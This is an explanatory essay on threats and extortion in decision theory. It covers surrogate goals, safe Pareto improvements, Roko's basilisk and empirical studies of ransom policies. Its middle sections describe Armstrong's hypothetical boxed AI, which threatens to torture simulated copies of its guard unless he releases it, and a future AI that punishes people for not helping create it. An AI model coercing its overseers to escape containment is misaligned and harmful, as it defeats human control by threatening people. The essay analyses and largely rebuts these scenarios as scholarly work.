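| What the other party would do if she could not respond to pressure | Threat, if she could only ever accept half: he would take $50 rather than nothing | Threat, if she could only ever pay $450: he would sell at that price |

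The first baseline is the easiest to apply, but it counts even very hard bargains as offers. Examples are a demand for $99 of the $100 and a passer-by's proposal to pull a drowning child out of a pond for $1,000. Most people would call the passer-by's proposal extortion, because they think he should save the child anyway.

Nozick used the second baseline in his essay *Coercion* (1969). He compared a proposal with the "normal or expected course of events" and noted that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one is the one the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal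 a threat.

This fits common moral judgments, but people disagree about what morality requires. When firefighters strike for better pay, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering lives. If both had committed to refusing all threats, they would be in the same position as Kokotajlo's two AI systems.

Under the third baseline, an act counts as a threat if it is meant to put pressure on the other side. The dealer would rather sell for $450 than keep the painting, so he holds out only because he hopes the buyer will pay more. If the painting were worth $550 to him, he would refuse $500 from anybody, and his refusal would not be an attempt to influence her. This baseline is difficult to apply because it depends on what someone who does not respond to pressure would do instead. If the partner in the first case would accept any share, the other would ask for nearly the whole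 $100, and a demand for $80 would look generous by comparison.

Under the same baseline, a man who would enjoy harming the target, and would do so whether or not she could pay, is making an offer rather than a threat when he proposes to stop for a fee. If she accepts such offers, a threatener has a reason to become cruel. She could refuse people who made themselves cruel for this purpose, but she would need to know their history.

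A follower of a policy-based theory might not need the labels, since she already asks how others would act if they foresaw her answer. Threateners who expect her to pay will look for secrets to use against her, while traders who expect her to buy will bring goods she wants. But asking this does not settle how she should answer the demand for $80. Refusing gets her $50 if her partner foresees her refusal and adjusts to it, but nothing if he has already committed to walking away, so the problem of the two equilibria remains.

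### Surrogate goals

Agents that cannot agree about what is fair might still be able to make their fights less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed one way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann first published the idea in 2017 and called it a *surrogate goal*. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

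In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and that Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also intensely wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob now threatens to make the sphere, and Alice responds just as she would have responded to a death threat. Suppose she pays nine times in ten, and the tenth time she refuses and he follows through. Bob collects as much money as before, but when Alice refuses, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

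The change is meant to limit the damage when threats fail. It makes the worst cell of the matrix less terrible by Alice's original standards, but it doesn't protect her money or make her any more likely to refuse, so it leaves the symmetry objection unanswered.

Baumann lists several conditions for this to work:

- The new goal must not interfere with the rest of Alice's life. Platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur, so she can normally ignore them. She could also arrange to care about spheres only when somebody makes one as part of a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from trades.
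- Bob must prefer threatening the sphere alone to threatening both the sphere and her life. A goal without an upper limit may help. If bigger spheres are worse, he can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one.
- Bob must believe that her goals have changed. If he thinks it is a trick, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she had done nothing. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a motive to hide the fact, so it is easier for her to announce the change beforehand.
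- Threatening her must be about as attractive as it was. If making spheres is cheaper or legally safer than killing people, she will receive more threats. If it is harder, threateners may want to punish her for making the change, and they would aim the punishment at something she already cared about.

The last condition is hard to meet because it depends on costs that Alice may not know. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines the case where only the threatener knows how much following through would hurt him, for example by damaging his reputation. Costs can also change, for example if a new mining method made platinum cheap.

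Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make one kind of sphere pressures only one person, and Bob may go back to threatening Alice's life. The family would need to coordinate their surrogate goals, but each member might prefer an unusual one that attracted fewer threats.

Alice may also want to undo the change. Once she cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them as she once had to protect her life, so she might adopt another surrogate goal to draw threats away from them. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to reject the idea. Baumann thinks she could commit to making no further changes. He adds that a follower of UDT would not have to alter her goals, because she would take threats about spheres seriously if that was the best policy by her original goals.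 Whether an artificial agent would treat the two kinds of threat alike is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to test in language models.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalize surrogate goals by looking for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements, even when nobody knows how the parties would otherwise behave. They call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI).

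In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A country without an army would lose badly to a country with one, so both normally raise armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight. The parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. Each pair of figures gives Aliceland's payoff first.

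| | With armies | Without armies: what the commissions count | Without armies: what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same decision under new labels, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless clash, and otherwise the outcome is unchanged. The parliaments don't need to know which would have happened. For instance, if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

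Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. The second assumption can fail if names or context affect people's choices, as Schelling thought they often did. The commissions must also care about the substitute payoffs, perhaps because their contracts pay them accordingly. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's giving a matching one, because otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed Aliceland.

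This approach avoids a dispute that can block an ordinary agreement. If two players of Chicken each expect the other to swerve, neither will see tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players first commit to converting each combination of moves into a better result, then write their moves on paper. In one example, a crash worth −9 to each player becomes a result worth −2, and a win worth 5 to one and 1 to the other becomes 5 and 3. The players don't have to agree on who would have won, because each new result is at least as good for both as the one it replaces.

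The conversion in that example uses payments between the players and an option that would otherwise be too bad to choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made SPIs substantially more common in randomly generated games. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), considers commitments that others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

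There may be several SPIs, and the parties may disagree about which to use. If the desert game had another version in which a clash gave Aliceland the desert peacefully, Aliceland would prefer that version and Bobbesia would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever SPI the other asks for, since it will still do at least as well as it would without one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs SPIs through *renegotiation*, in which the parties keep their original strategies but replace the outcome with a better one if those strategies clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that demand 50% and 80% of something. Their original strategies would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fail to agree and fight for control, but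 neither sets off the device.

However, an agent that expects a clash to be mild may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If the second system would have demanded only 50% without the safeguard, the first could end up in a fight it would otherwise have avoided. The first system would therefore want assurance that the second had not raised its demand because of the safeguard. Oesterheld has also pointed out that showing an SPI is better than the parties' default strategies does not show that they should choose it over every other alternative.

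The order of commitments may matter too. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that fixes its demands first can set them high, knowing that once it adopts the surrogate goal, threats that fail and are carried out won't hurt anything it originally cared about. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about those threats, so it has a reason to moderate its demands.

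## Threats from an agent that does not yet exist

The threateners described so far all exist when their targets decide, and most of them send a demand. In July 2010 a user called Roko argued on Less Wrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had founded, that people might already be under threat from an AI that nobody had built yet. This AI would send no demand. People would help to create it because they predicted that it would punish those who had not helped.

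The argument became known as *Roko's basilisk*, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if it is correct, anyone who understands it is at risk. Less Wrong users did not generally accept it, according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. The argument is the most extreme example of an acausal incentive in this literature, since the punishment would come years or decades after the behaviour it was supposed to influence.

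### Roko's argument

Roko was criticizing a proposal for making AI safe. Yudkowsky had suggested that a very powerful AI should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Roko combined this goal with Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Somebody eventually builds an AI with this goal, and it is so powerful that nothing can oppose it.
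2. The AI does enormous good, so by its own standards it should come into existence as early as possible.
3. Some people alive before then can foresee the AI. They could speed up its arrival by giving money to efforts to prevent human extinction.
4. They would give more if they foresaw that the AI would punish them for holding back.
5. The AI follows a decision theory in which being foreseen can give it a reason to act, even after the people who foresaw it have made their choices.
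6. So the AI punishes people who knew about the risk of extinction and did not give all their disposable income.

Roko presented this as an ominous possibility, not a forecast. The AI would be especially likely to target people who had thought about the argument, because they could best imagine the AI's reasoning. He granted that this would be unjust and concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way about humanity's values.

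Yudkowsky replied to this version that torture and blackmail are contrary to the values the AI is supposed to have. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as putting the probability of a friendly AI that tortures people for not helping it at "~0". He added that if he had expected a design to behave like that, he would have built a different AI. This answers the argument for a benevolent AI, but later versions require only an AI that wants something it can't get unless it exists.

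### Alice and Bob

In a simpler version with two agents, Alice lives before Bob. She is certain that he will exist, and she knows his source code exactly. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice predicts this from the code, so she leaves the money.

Here the target, Alice, predicts the threatener, Bob, whereas in mechanical blackmail the blackmailer predicts the target. Bob is therefore the one with an acausal incentive. Alice's reason for paying is causal, because Bob will see what she did and respond to it. Even a follower of CDT would pay if she were sure that Bob would punish her for refusing. It is harder to explain why Bob would punish her, since by the time he exists she has either left the money or not, and punishing her would leave him worse off.

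If Bob follows CDT, he won't punish Alice, and she can see this in his code. If he follows TDT or UDT, he may reason that Alice predicted his choice by working through his decision procedure, so her prediction depended on what that procedure recommends. He is then in a position like that of Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching town safely.

But the hitchhiker pays after getting what he wanted, whereas Bob has to punish Alice only if she gives him nothing. His policy therefore benefits him only if it changes what she does. Suppose her money is worth 1,000 to him and punishing her would cost him 10.

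| Bob's result | Alice gives only if she foresees punishment | Alice never gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes those who do not give | +1,000 | −10 |
| Bob punishes nobody | 0 | 0 |

Bob has a reason to be a punisher only if Alice is the kind of person who gives in.

The example assumes most of what Roko's argument needs. Alice knows that Bob will exist, what he wants, how he decides, and that the code she is reading is his. Bob can find out what she did and can hurt her. A living person knows none of this about a future AI, and may be dead before it exists. To punish the dead, the AI would have to simulate them, and the threat would work only on people who cared what happened to a simulation of themselves or thought they might be one.

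### An AI that makes its own hostages

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, devised a case that shows how such a simulation could put pressure on someone. Dave is guarding an AI confined to a computer. It can communicate with him only through a text terminal, and it has failed to persuade him to release it. As he is about to leave, it threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It says that every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and have all the experiences he has had since, and that it will torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

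If there are three million copies and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of them or the original, the chance that he is the original is 1 in 3,000,001. The philosopher Adam Elga discussed a similar threat, in which Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and that he ought to surrender.

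A commenter on Armstrong's case described it as a hostage situation in which the captor has a factory for producing more hostages and the negotiator can't send in armed police. Dave can only meet the demand or decide that the hostages don't count. The comparison fits well if Dave is sure he is the original but cares about the copies. It also explains why an AI that cares only about paperclips would be harder to blackmail in this way than one that cares about conscious beings. The comparison fits less well if Dave fears for himself, because a negotiator in a real kidnapping knows he isn't one of the hostages.

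The factory changes Ellsberg's calculation because a captor who can easily double the number of hostages can halve the critical risk each time. Suppose Dave thinks releasing the AI would be as bad as the torture of 10,000 copies. He should comply with a threat to torture 20,000 if he thinks the AI is more than 50% likely to carry it out. With three million copies, that threshold falls to about 0.33%.

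Yudkowsky replied that he would always press the reset button. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know this and see no point in threatening him. Others raised the symmetry objection, that the AI could have committed itself to making the threat whatever it foresaw. Another commenter proposed a defence that reverses the hostage tactic by rewarding copies instead of threatening them. Dave could resolve that, if he ever built a friendly AI, he would have it create far more copies of himself in the same situation and reward those that refused. The boxed AI can run only a limited number of simulations, so Dave would more likely be a copy that is rewarded for refusing than one that is tortured. This helps only if Dave succeeds in building the friendly AI and it can run more copies than the boxed one.

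In practice, an AI that knows Dave only from a text terminal can hardly copy his mind, and it can't show him that the copies exist. Still, Armstrong's AI is better placed to make a threat than Roko's, because it already exists, has told Dave what it wants, and will gain its freedom if he gives in.

### Nothing to gain by punishing

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a Q&A for anxious Less Wrong users, reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky explained why he thought Roko's argument fails. He said the most blatant obstacle was that the AI would have no incentive to carry out the threat. Punishing people for past actions uses up resources and cannot change those actions.

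Yudkowsky did not think this obstacle was conclusive, because it relies on CDT. CDT also implies that two people in a *prisoner's dilemma* should betray each other, because betrayal is better for each of them whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did it. Many people reject that result, and he pointed out that most of their alternatives to CDT also cast doubt on the obstacle.

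It then matters how a future AI would come to follow one of these alternatives. Less Wrong users argued about this in 2026, after one of them had asked for a single clear reason to dismiss threats of this kind. A commenter said that an AI that started out with CDT might well rewrite itself to become a better partner in deals, but only for deals that began after the rewrite. The change could not affect forecasts that people had already made, so the AI would have no reason to start punishing them. (Followers of CDT refuse to rewrite themselves in retro blackmail for the same reason.)

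The questioner replied that the AI might have adopted TDT before it became powerful. The commenter answered that learning about a theory isn't the same as adopting it, and that somebody would have to build it into the AI. This seems right, but it makes the obstacle depend on how people design and train the AI, so it does not show that no AI could have a reason to punish.

### Whether the fear tracks the facts

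Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to influence people in this way would much rather have them believe in the punishment than carry it out. If Alice is frightened of Bob whether or not he would really punish her, he gets the money without having to punish her. He has a reason to follow through only if she can distinguish a Bob who would punish her from a Bob who would not. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to make that distinction even if they tried.

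The point can be put in figures. Let *s* be the probability that Alice gives if Bob is really a punisher, and *f* the probability that she gives if he isn't. With the earlier payoffs, being a punisher changes Bob's average result by

(*s* − *f*) × 1,000 − (1 − *s*) × 10

If Alice is 30% likely to give whether or not Bob is a punisher, he loses 7 on average by being one. If she is 31% likely to give to a punisher and 30% likely to give to anyone else, he gains about 3 on average. So when Bob loses little by punishing, the threat can benefit him even if Alice predicts him poorly, but her fear has to depend at least slightly on what he would actually do.

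It is hard to see how a living person's fear could depend on what a future AI will be like. People become afraid after reading an argument on the internet, and they would have read the same argument whatever kind of AI was eventually built. Their fear is like the desert driver's judgement of a hitchhiker's cold manner, which doesn't depend on whether the hitchhiker would actually pay.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that imagining an AI in enough detail to make a specific, conditional deal with it would take "an actually huge brain". The 2026 questioner doubted that so much detail was necessary. Most of the AI's mind would be irrelevant to whether it punished people, and the relevant part might be a short argument that a human can follow. Someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be confident that it values its queen above a pawn.

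*Acausal normalcy* (2023), an essay in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to dispel fears about acausal threats, gives some support to this reply. Critch argues that distant agents could reach an agreement without simulating each other, by writing out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes much less computation. If he is right, the size of a human brain is not the main problem. But a reviewer of his essay was unconvinced that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and the known results hardly extend beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

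Even a short proof needs true premises. The prediction about the chess program relies on the rules of chess, which everyone knows, but nobody knows the decision procedure of an AI that doesn't exist. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily punish anyone, even if we can safely assume that it would rather exist than not. Punishing is worthwhile only if people give in to the prospect of it, and the person thinking about it still has to decide whether to give in. The questioner acknowledged that "yes, it would punish" and "no, it wouldn't" might both be self-confirming answers, and relied on the existence of frightened people to choose between them. But if these people would be frightened of any future AI, their fear gives this one no reason to punish anyone.

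### Refusing to take part

A person can also refuse all such threats as a policy. Yudkowsky says that rational agents ignore blackmail, but nobody has proved that the policy-based theories always recommend this, and the symmetry objection applies here too. The questioner can still adopt the policy, despite worrying that it was too late after thinking about the argument for so long. The delay would matter if refusal worked only as a visible commitment made in advance, but the AI in Roko's argument is supposed to care about how a person's decision depends on its own procedure. It gains as little from threatening someone who decides to refuse today as from threatening someone who decided years ago.

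### Rival agents

Alice faces a threat only from Bob, but people who try to guess what future AIs will want can imagine threats that conflict. If one AI would punish everyone who didn't help it, and another that hates the first would punish anyone who helped the first, they can't satisfy both. A commenter in the 2026 exchange added that giving in to the AIs most inclined to extortion would encourage others to make counter-threats.

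The questioner replied that the threats are not equally likely. Roko's version is famous, and any AI might want to have been created, whereas fewer would want to punish people for creating a particular rival. The questioner also replied that the possible AIs might cooperate. They would all benefit if people were afraid to delay building AI, whatever else they wanted, so they could act as a single threatener.

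The commenter answered that a story's fame among humans has very little influence on which AI they build. He also doubted that the AIs were natural allies, since making one more likely to exist usually makes another less likely. An AI that cared about human welfare would have particular reason to oppose such an alliance.

This objection applies even if the rival threats don't balance exactly. If a person has a 3 in a million chance of being punished for not helping and a 2 in a million chance of being punished for helping, the difference favours helping by 1 in a million. But nobody has a method for estimating either number, and a small error in one of them would reverse the advice. Someone who wanted to obey would also have to know which actions make which AI more likely.

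### Norms among many agents

Critch thinks an agent should ask what distant agents as a group would value or tolerate, instead of concentrating on a deal with a particular one, "who might end up treating us quite badly". If distant agents can reason about each other at all, there are probably many of them. Critch compares this approach to moral philosophy and suggests that the resulting norms would include respect for boundaries, which means getting others' consent before entering their home or interfering with their part of the universe. Such a norm would presumably count against extortion.

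However, he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms. His reviewer agreed that considering all the agents together is useful, but thought it far from clear that boundaries would be central. Powerful agents have less to fear from others, and so less reason to be considerate. They might not count humans as members of the group, or might judge humans badly for how they treat animals.

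The questioner argued from this last doubt that humans might be too simple for the norms to protect but still be open to threats. That is possible, but only if being a party to the norms takes better reasoning than being a target does. An agent becomes a party to such norms by reasoning about what others would agree to, and it becomes a target for an acausal threat by reasoning about what another agent would do. Nobody has given grounds for thinking that humans can reason well enough to be threatened but not well enough to be protected.

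### Small chances of enormous harm

Despite these objections, a worried person may still say that the probability isn't zero and that the harm would be immense. This resembles *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and claims to have magical powers. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the mugger promises an extremely long and happy life in return. He can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile, however unlikely he is to deliver it.

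One answer to Pascal's mugging is that the mugger might equally be a malevolent magician who punishes people for paying, so the possibilities cancel out. The questioner thought Roko's case was different because people expect someone to build very powerful AI, while nobody expects to meet a magician. This breaks the symmetry to some extent, but expecting a powerful AI is not the same as expecting one that tortures simulations of people who failed to help it.

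One participant thought the probability was about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of a hundred, and listed conditions that would all have to hold:

- Enough information about the person's brain survives for the AI to recreate her.
- The AI finds it worthwhile to do so.
- It prefers punishing her to any other use of the simulation.
- Its way of making decisions leads it to punish someone who can no longer affect anything.
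- No other powerful agent has a better use for the resources and stops it.

The questioner thought that responding to the threat would change the probability of something significant happening by more than 1 in 1,000. Fairly ordinary disagreements can produce a gap this large. If the five conditions are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the chance that all of them hold is 1 in 10 billion. At 25% each, it is about 1 in 1,000. The questioner also rejected some of the conditions, saying that an approximate simulation might be enough.

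With so little evidence, neither number should carry much weight. A more basic problem is the rule that a large enough harm can make up for any lack of probability. A kidnapper has to seize somebody before he can threaten to kill them, and the AI in Armstrong's box needs computing power to make its copies. But people need no such means to imagine a punishment as long and painful as they like, which drives the critical risk towards zero. Someone who followed the rule would have to obey any threat that anyone could think up. Exactly where to stop applying the rule is an unsolved problem, because it is often sensible to guard against unlikely disasters, though people usually have some way of estimating the chances of those disasters.

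### Which objections apply more widely

In April 2026 the questioner published a long essay arguing that the matter was still open, because Less Wrong users agreed that the threat doesn't work but disagreed about why, and none of their objections was conclusive. This doesn't follow, because Roko's argument needs all of its premises, and people can reasonably be confident that it fails without agreeing on which premise is false. A commenter objected that the essay addressed how bad the suffering would be but gave too little attention to how likely it was. He suggested writing out a program that reasons its way into giving in to such a threat, so that others could check each step.

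Which objection is right matters more for other threats. The table compares Roko's AI with Armstrong's and with a future case in which two AI systems can read each other's code.

| Objection | Roko's future AI | Armstrong's boxed AI | Two AIs that can read each other's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing gains nothing after a refusal | Applies | Applies, unless it tortures the copies before Dave answers | Applies, unless the threatener has already bound itself |
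| A bluff would work just as well | Applies | Applies, since Dave can't see inside | Does not apply, since the code would reveal a bluff |
| The target knows too little about the threatener | Applies | Applies in part: Dave knows the demand, but not whether the threat is real | Does not apply |
| The target can refuse as a policy | Applies | Applies | Applies, but the threatener can have a policy too |
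| Rivals may demand the opposite | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The probability is tiny | Applies | Depends on whether it could really copy Dave | Does not apply if the code shows that it would follow through |

The strongest objections to Roko's scenario concern rivals, tiny probabilities and the target's ignorance, and they depend on how little anyone can know about an agent that doesn't exist yet. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worried about advanced AIs threatening each other once they exist. The AIs' defences would be that a threatener gains nothing by following through and that a target can adopt a policy of refusing. Followers of policy-based theories dispute the first defence in some cases, and threateners can have policies of their own, which complicates the second.

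## What records of real kidnappings show about refusing to pay

The arguments for refusing threats assume that threateners leave known refusers alone. For kidnapping, this is a factual claim. The United States and Britain have said for decades that they do not negotiate with terrorists, while several other Western governments have made deals to free their citizens. Briggs (2022) reports in *We do not negotiate with terrorists* that American and British politicians argue that negotiating is morally indefensible and likely to encourage more terrorism. If negotiating does encourage terrorism, kidnappers should seize fewer Americans and Britons than they would if those governments also paid.

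### How the American policy began

The U.S. no-concessions policy was not originally meant to deter kidnappings. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces it to a run of kidnappings in Latin America. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil seized the American ambassador. The U.S. government held that a host country had to protect foreign diplomats and do whatever would get them back, and Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for him. Other Latin American and Caribbean governments later did the same for American diplomats, with tacit U.S. approval.

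American officials mainly wanted to avoid dealing directly with the kidnappers. In 1970 the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, demanded 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser. The United States urged Uruguay to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. The Tupamaros killed Mitrione ten days after seizing him.

The public refusal came in March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. The prisoners it wanted freed included Sirhan Sirhan, who had assassinated Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about this demand, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard the news and, hours later, murdered both Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer about this one case became the general rule.

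Officials came to defend the rule as a deterrent, but RAND researchers in the 1970s found little evidence that it deterred kidnappers. Its other purposes include denying money to terrorist groups and keeping convicted terrorists in prison, so the rule might be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody.

### Evidence that concessions lead to more kidnappings

In 2012 David Cohen, the US Treasury official responsible for combating terrorist financing, said that hostage-takers seeking ransoms preferred not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would not be paid. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this on records from 1978 to 2013. It compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries whose governments reportedly make concessions (Austria,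 Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). Eight of these ten are in the EU, so the second and third groups overlap heavily.

The table gives the share of cases in which captors won concessions.

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
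| Ten countries reported to concede | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These differences are smaller than the governments' reputations suggest. Before 2001, captors won concessions for Americans more often than for citizens of the ten countries that supposedly concede. Even after 2001, captors won concessions in fewer than a quarter of the cases involving citizens of those ten countries. Still, a 24% chance of a concession is more than twice an 11% chance, and the difference could change the decision of a kidnapper whose break-even probability lay between the two.

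Brandt and colleagues used a *Bayesian Poisson changepoint model*, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as a random count around an average rate. That rate can depend on factors such as captors' success in past negotiations. It can also shift abruptly, for instance when a war begins, and the model estimates the dates of these shifts, called changepoints, from the data. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a range of more and less probable values for each date and effect instead of a single figure.

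They estimated that captors' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. The 87% figure is for the United States and Britain, which avoided that increase by mostly refusing to make concessions. Concessions raised the median rate at which kidnappers took citizens of the EU group by 80% after 2006, and citizens of the ten countries by 72% after 2008.

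Horner (2016) put this differently in a press release from the researchers' university, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, writing that countries that negotiated faced up to 87% more kidnappings than countries that did not pay. But the raw numbers do not show that citizens of countries that refuse to pay are kidnapped less often, since Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 taken since 2001. Sandler claims that many more would have been taken if Washington had paid. He told Horner that a government that gives in to free one hostage will have approximately one more taken.

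An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), followed kidnappings, aircraft hijackings and other hostage-takings over time. Past concessions affected later kidnappings more than past violent endings or deaths did. Kidnappings tended to be less common when hijackings were more common, so hostage-takers may switch between the two. If they do, judging a policy only by a fall in kidnappings would overstate its success.

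Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) reached a similar result by another method in *Negotiating with terrorists*, which analysed 1,448 hostage-takings in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. About a third involved negotiations, and in roughly half of those the captors got at least part of what they wanted. They measured terrorism as the logarithm of one plus the number of events, deaths and hostages in a country in a given year. Their estimates imply that when the share of negotiated cases rises by ten percentage points, the sum before taking the logarithm rises by about 10%.

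Arin and colleagues also concluded that failed negotiations are worse than successful ones. A 1% rise in the share of cases negotiated raised their index by 0.72%, while a 1% rise in the share negotiated successfully raised it by only 0.37%. But successes were half as common, so a 1% rise in them means half as many extra cases, and the two effects are almost equal per percentage point. The success rate also ceased to be statistically significant when they put both rates in the same analysis. This supports their view better, because it suggests that the effect comes from negotiating at all.

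Their method cannot calculate a negotiation rate for a country in a year with no hostage-taking. Of 3,500 combinations of country and year, only 603 had a rate, and the main analysis used 240. If a firm policy had stopped hostage-taking altogether, the years that followed would have been missing from the data.

Other results are mixed. In the team's monthly figures for three countries, more negotiation was followed by more terrorism in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia. The published version, by Arin, Feess and colleagues (2019), found a nonlinear effect, in which moderate rates of negotiation increased later attacks. START's literature review *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012) called the research on violent extremist organizations inconclusive. It cited a model by Sandler in which the effect of concessions depends on how willing the group is to take risks.

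### Evidence that captors do not spare refusers

Jenkins counted kidnappings in the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains. It lists 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest no-concessions policies, have the highest of these counts.

The American figures show no clear trend either. There were 78 kidnappings in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The 1990s total consists largely of kidnappings for cash in Latin America, above all in Colombia, so the fall after 2000 may not be due to deterrence, even though the United States kept to its policy more closely from 2001. With an average of about eight cases a year, it is hard to separate the effect of a policy from that of a single country's guerrilla war.

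New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups took hostage after 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Loertscher and Milton's *Held Hostage* (2015), published by the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, reached a similar conclusion. From 2010 to 2014, jihadist kidnappings of the six most affected nationalities generally rose with the overall trend. Kidnappings of French citizens did not noticeably increase, although France had a reputation for paying.

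One part of New America's data fits Cohen's claim better. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates took 130 Westerners, of whom only eight (6%) were American, although Americans made up 19% of all the hostages in the database. Al-Qaeda's branches in North Africa and Yemen depended heavily on ransoms, so they had more reason than most groups to avoid people whose government would not pay. Aspenia Online cites the nationalities of these groups' victims as a sign that terrorists take hostages because it works. Jenkins suggests another explanation for some of the cases, which is that Europeans were easier to seize in former French North Africa.

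### Why the studies can disagree

Nobody has counted how many people of each nationality were at risk. If, for illustration, 1,000,000 Americans and 200,000 Italians had worked in dangerous areas, kidnappers would have taken about 23 of every 100,000 Americans and 74 of every 100,000 Italians, and refusing to pay would look very effective. If equal numbers had worked there, refusing would look like a failure on the same data. Comparing a country with its own past, as Brandt and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem. But the number of people at risk also changes over time, particularly when a country sends soldiers, contractors and journalists to a war.

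Many captors also seize whoever is within reach. Loertscher and Milton concluded that a hostage's nationality affects what happens in captivity but does not seem to affect who gets kidnapped. In some conflict zones, a criminal gang will take anyone it can and sell them to a terrorist group, so the gang may not know or care where the victim comes from.

Concessions could cause more kidnappings without making the paying country's citizens especially attractive targets, which could reconcile much of the evidence. A ransom lets a group buy weapons and expand, and the group's next victim may be a citizen of any country. WRVO's *The Dynamics Of Demanding Ransom From Nations* (2014), an interview with the reporter Rukmini Callimachi, describes Western governments as in effect funding al-Qaeda's operations. A government that refused to pay would bear all the harm of refusing but share the benefit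 with every other country. Arin and colleagues found no statistically significant effects spreading from one country to another, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out.

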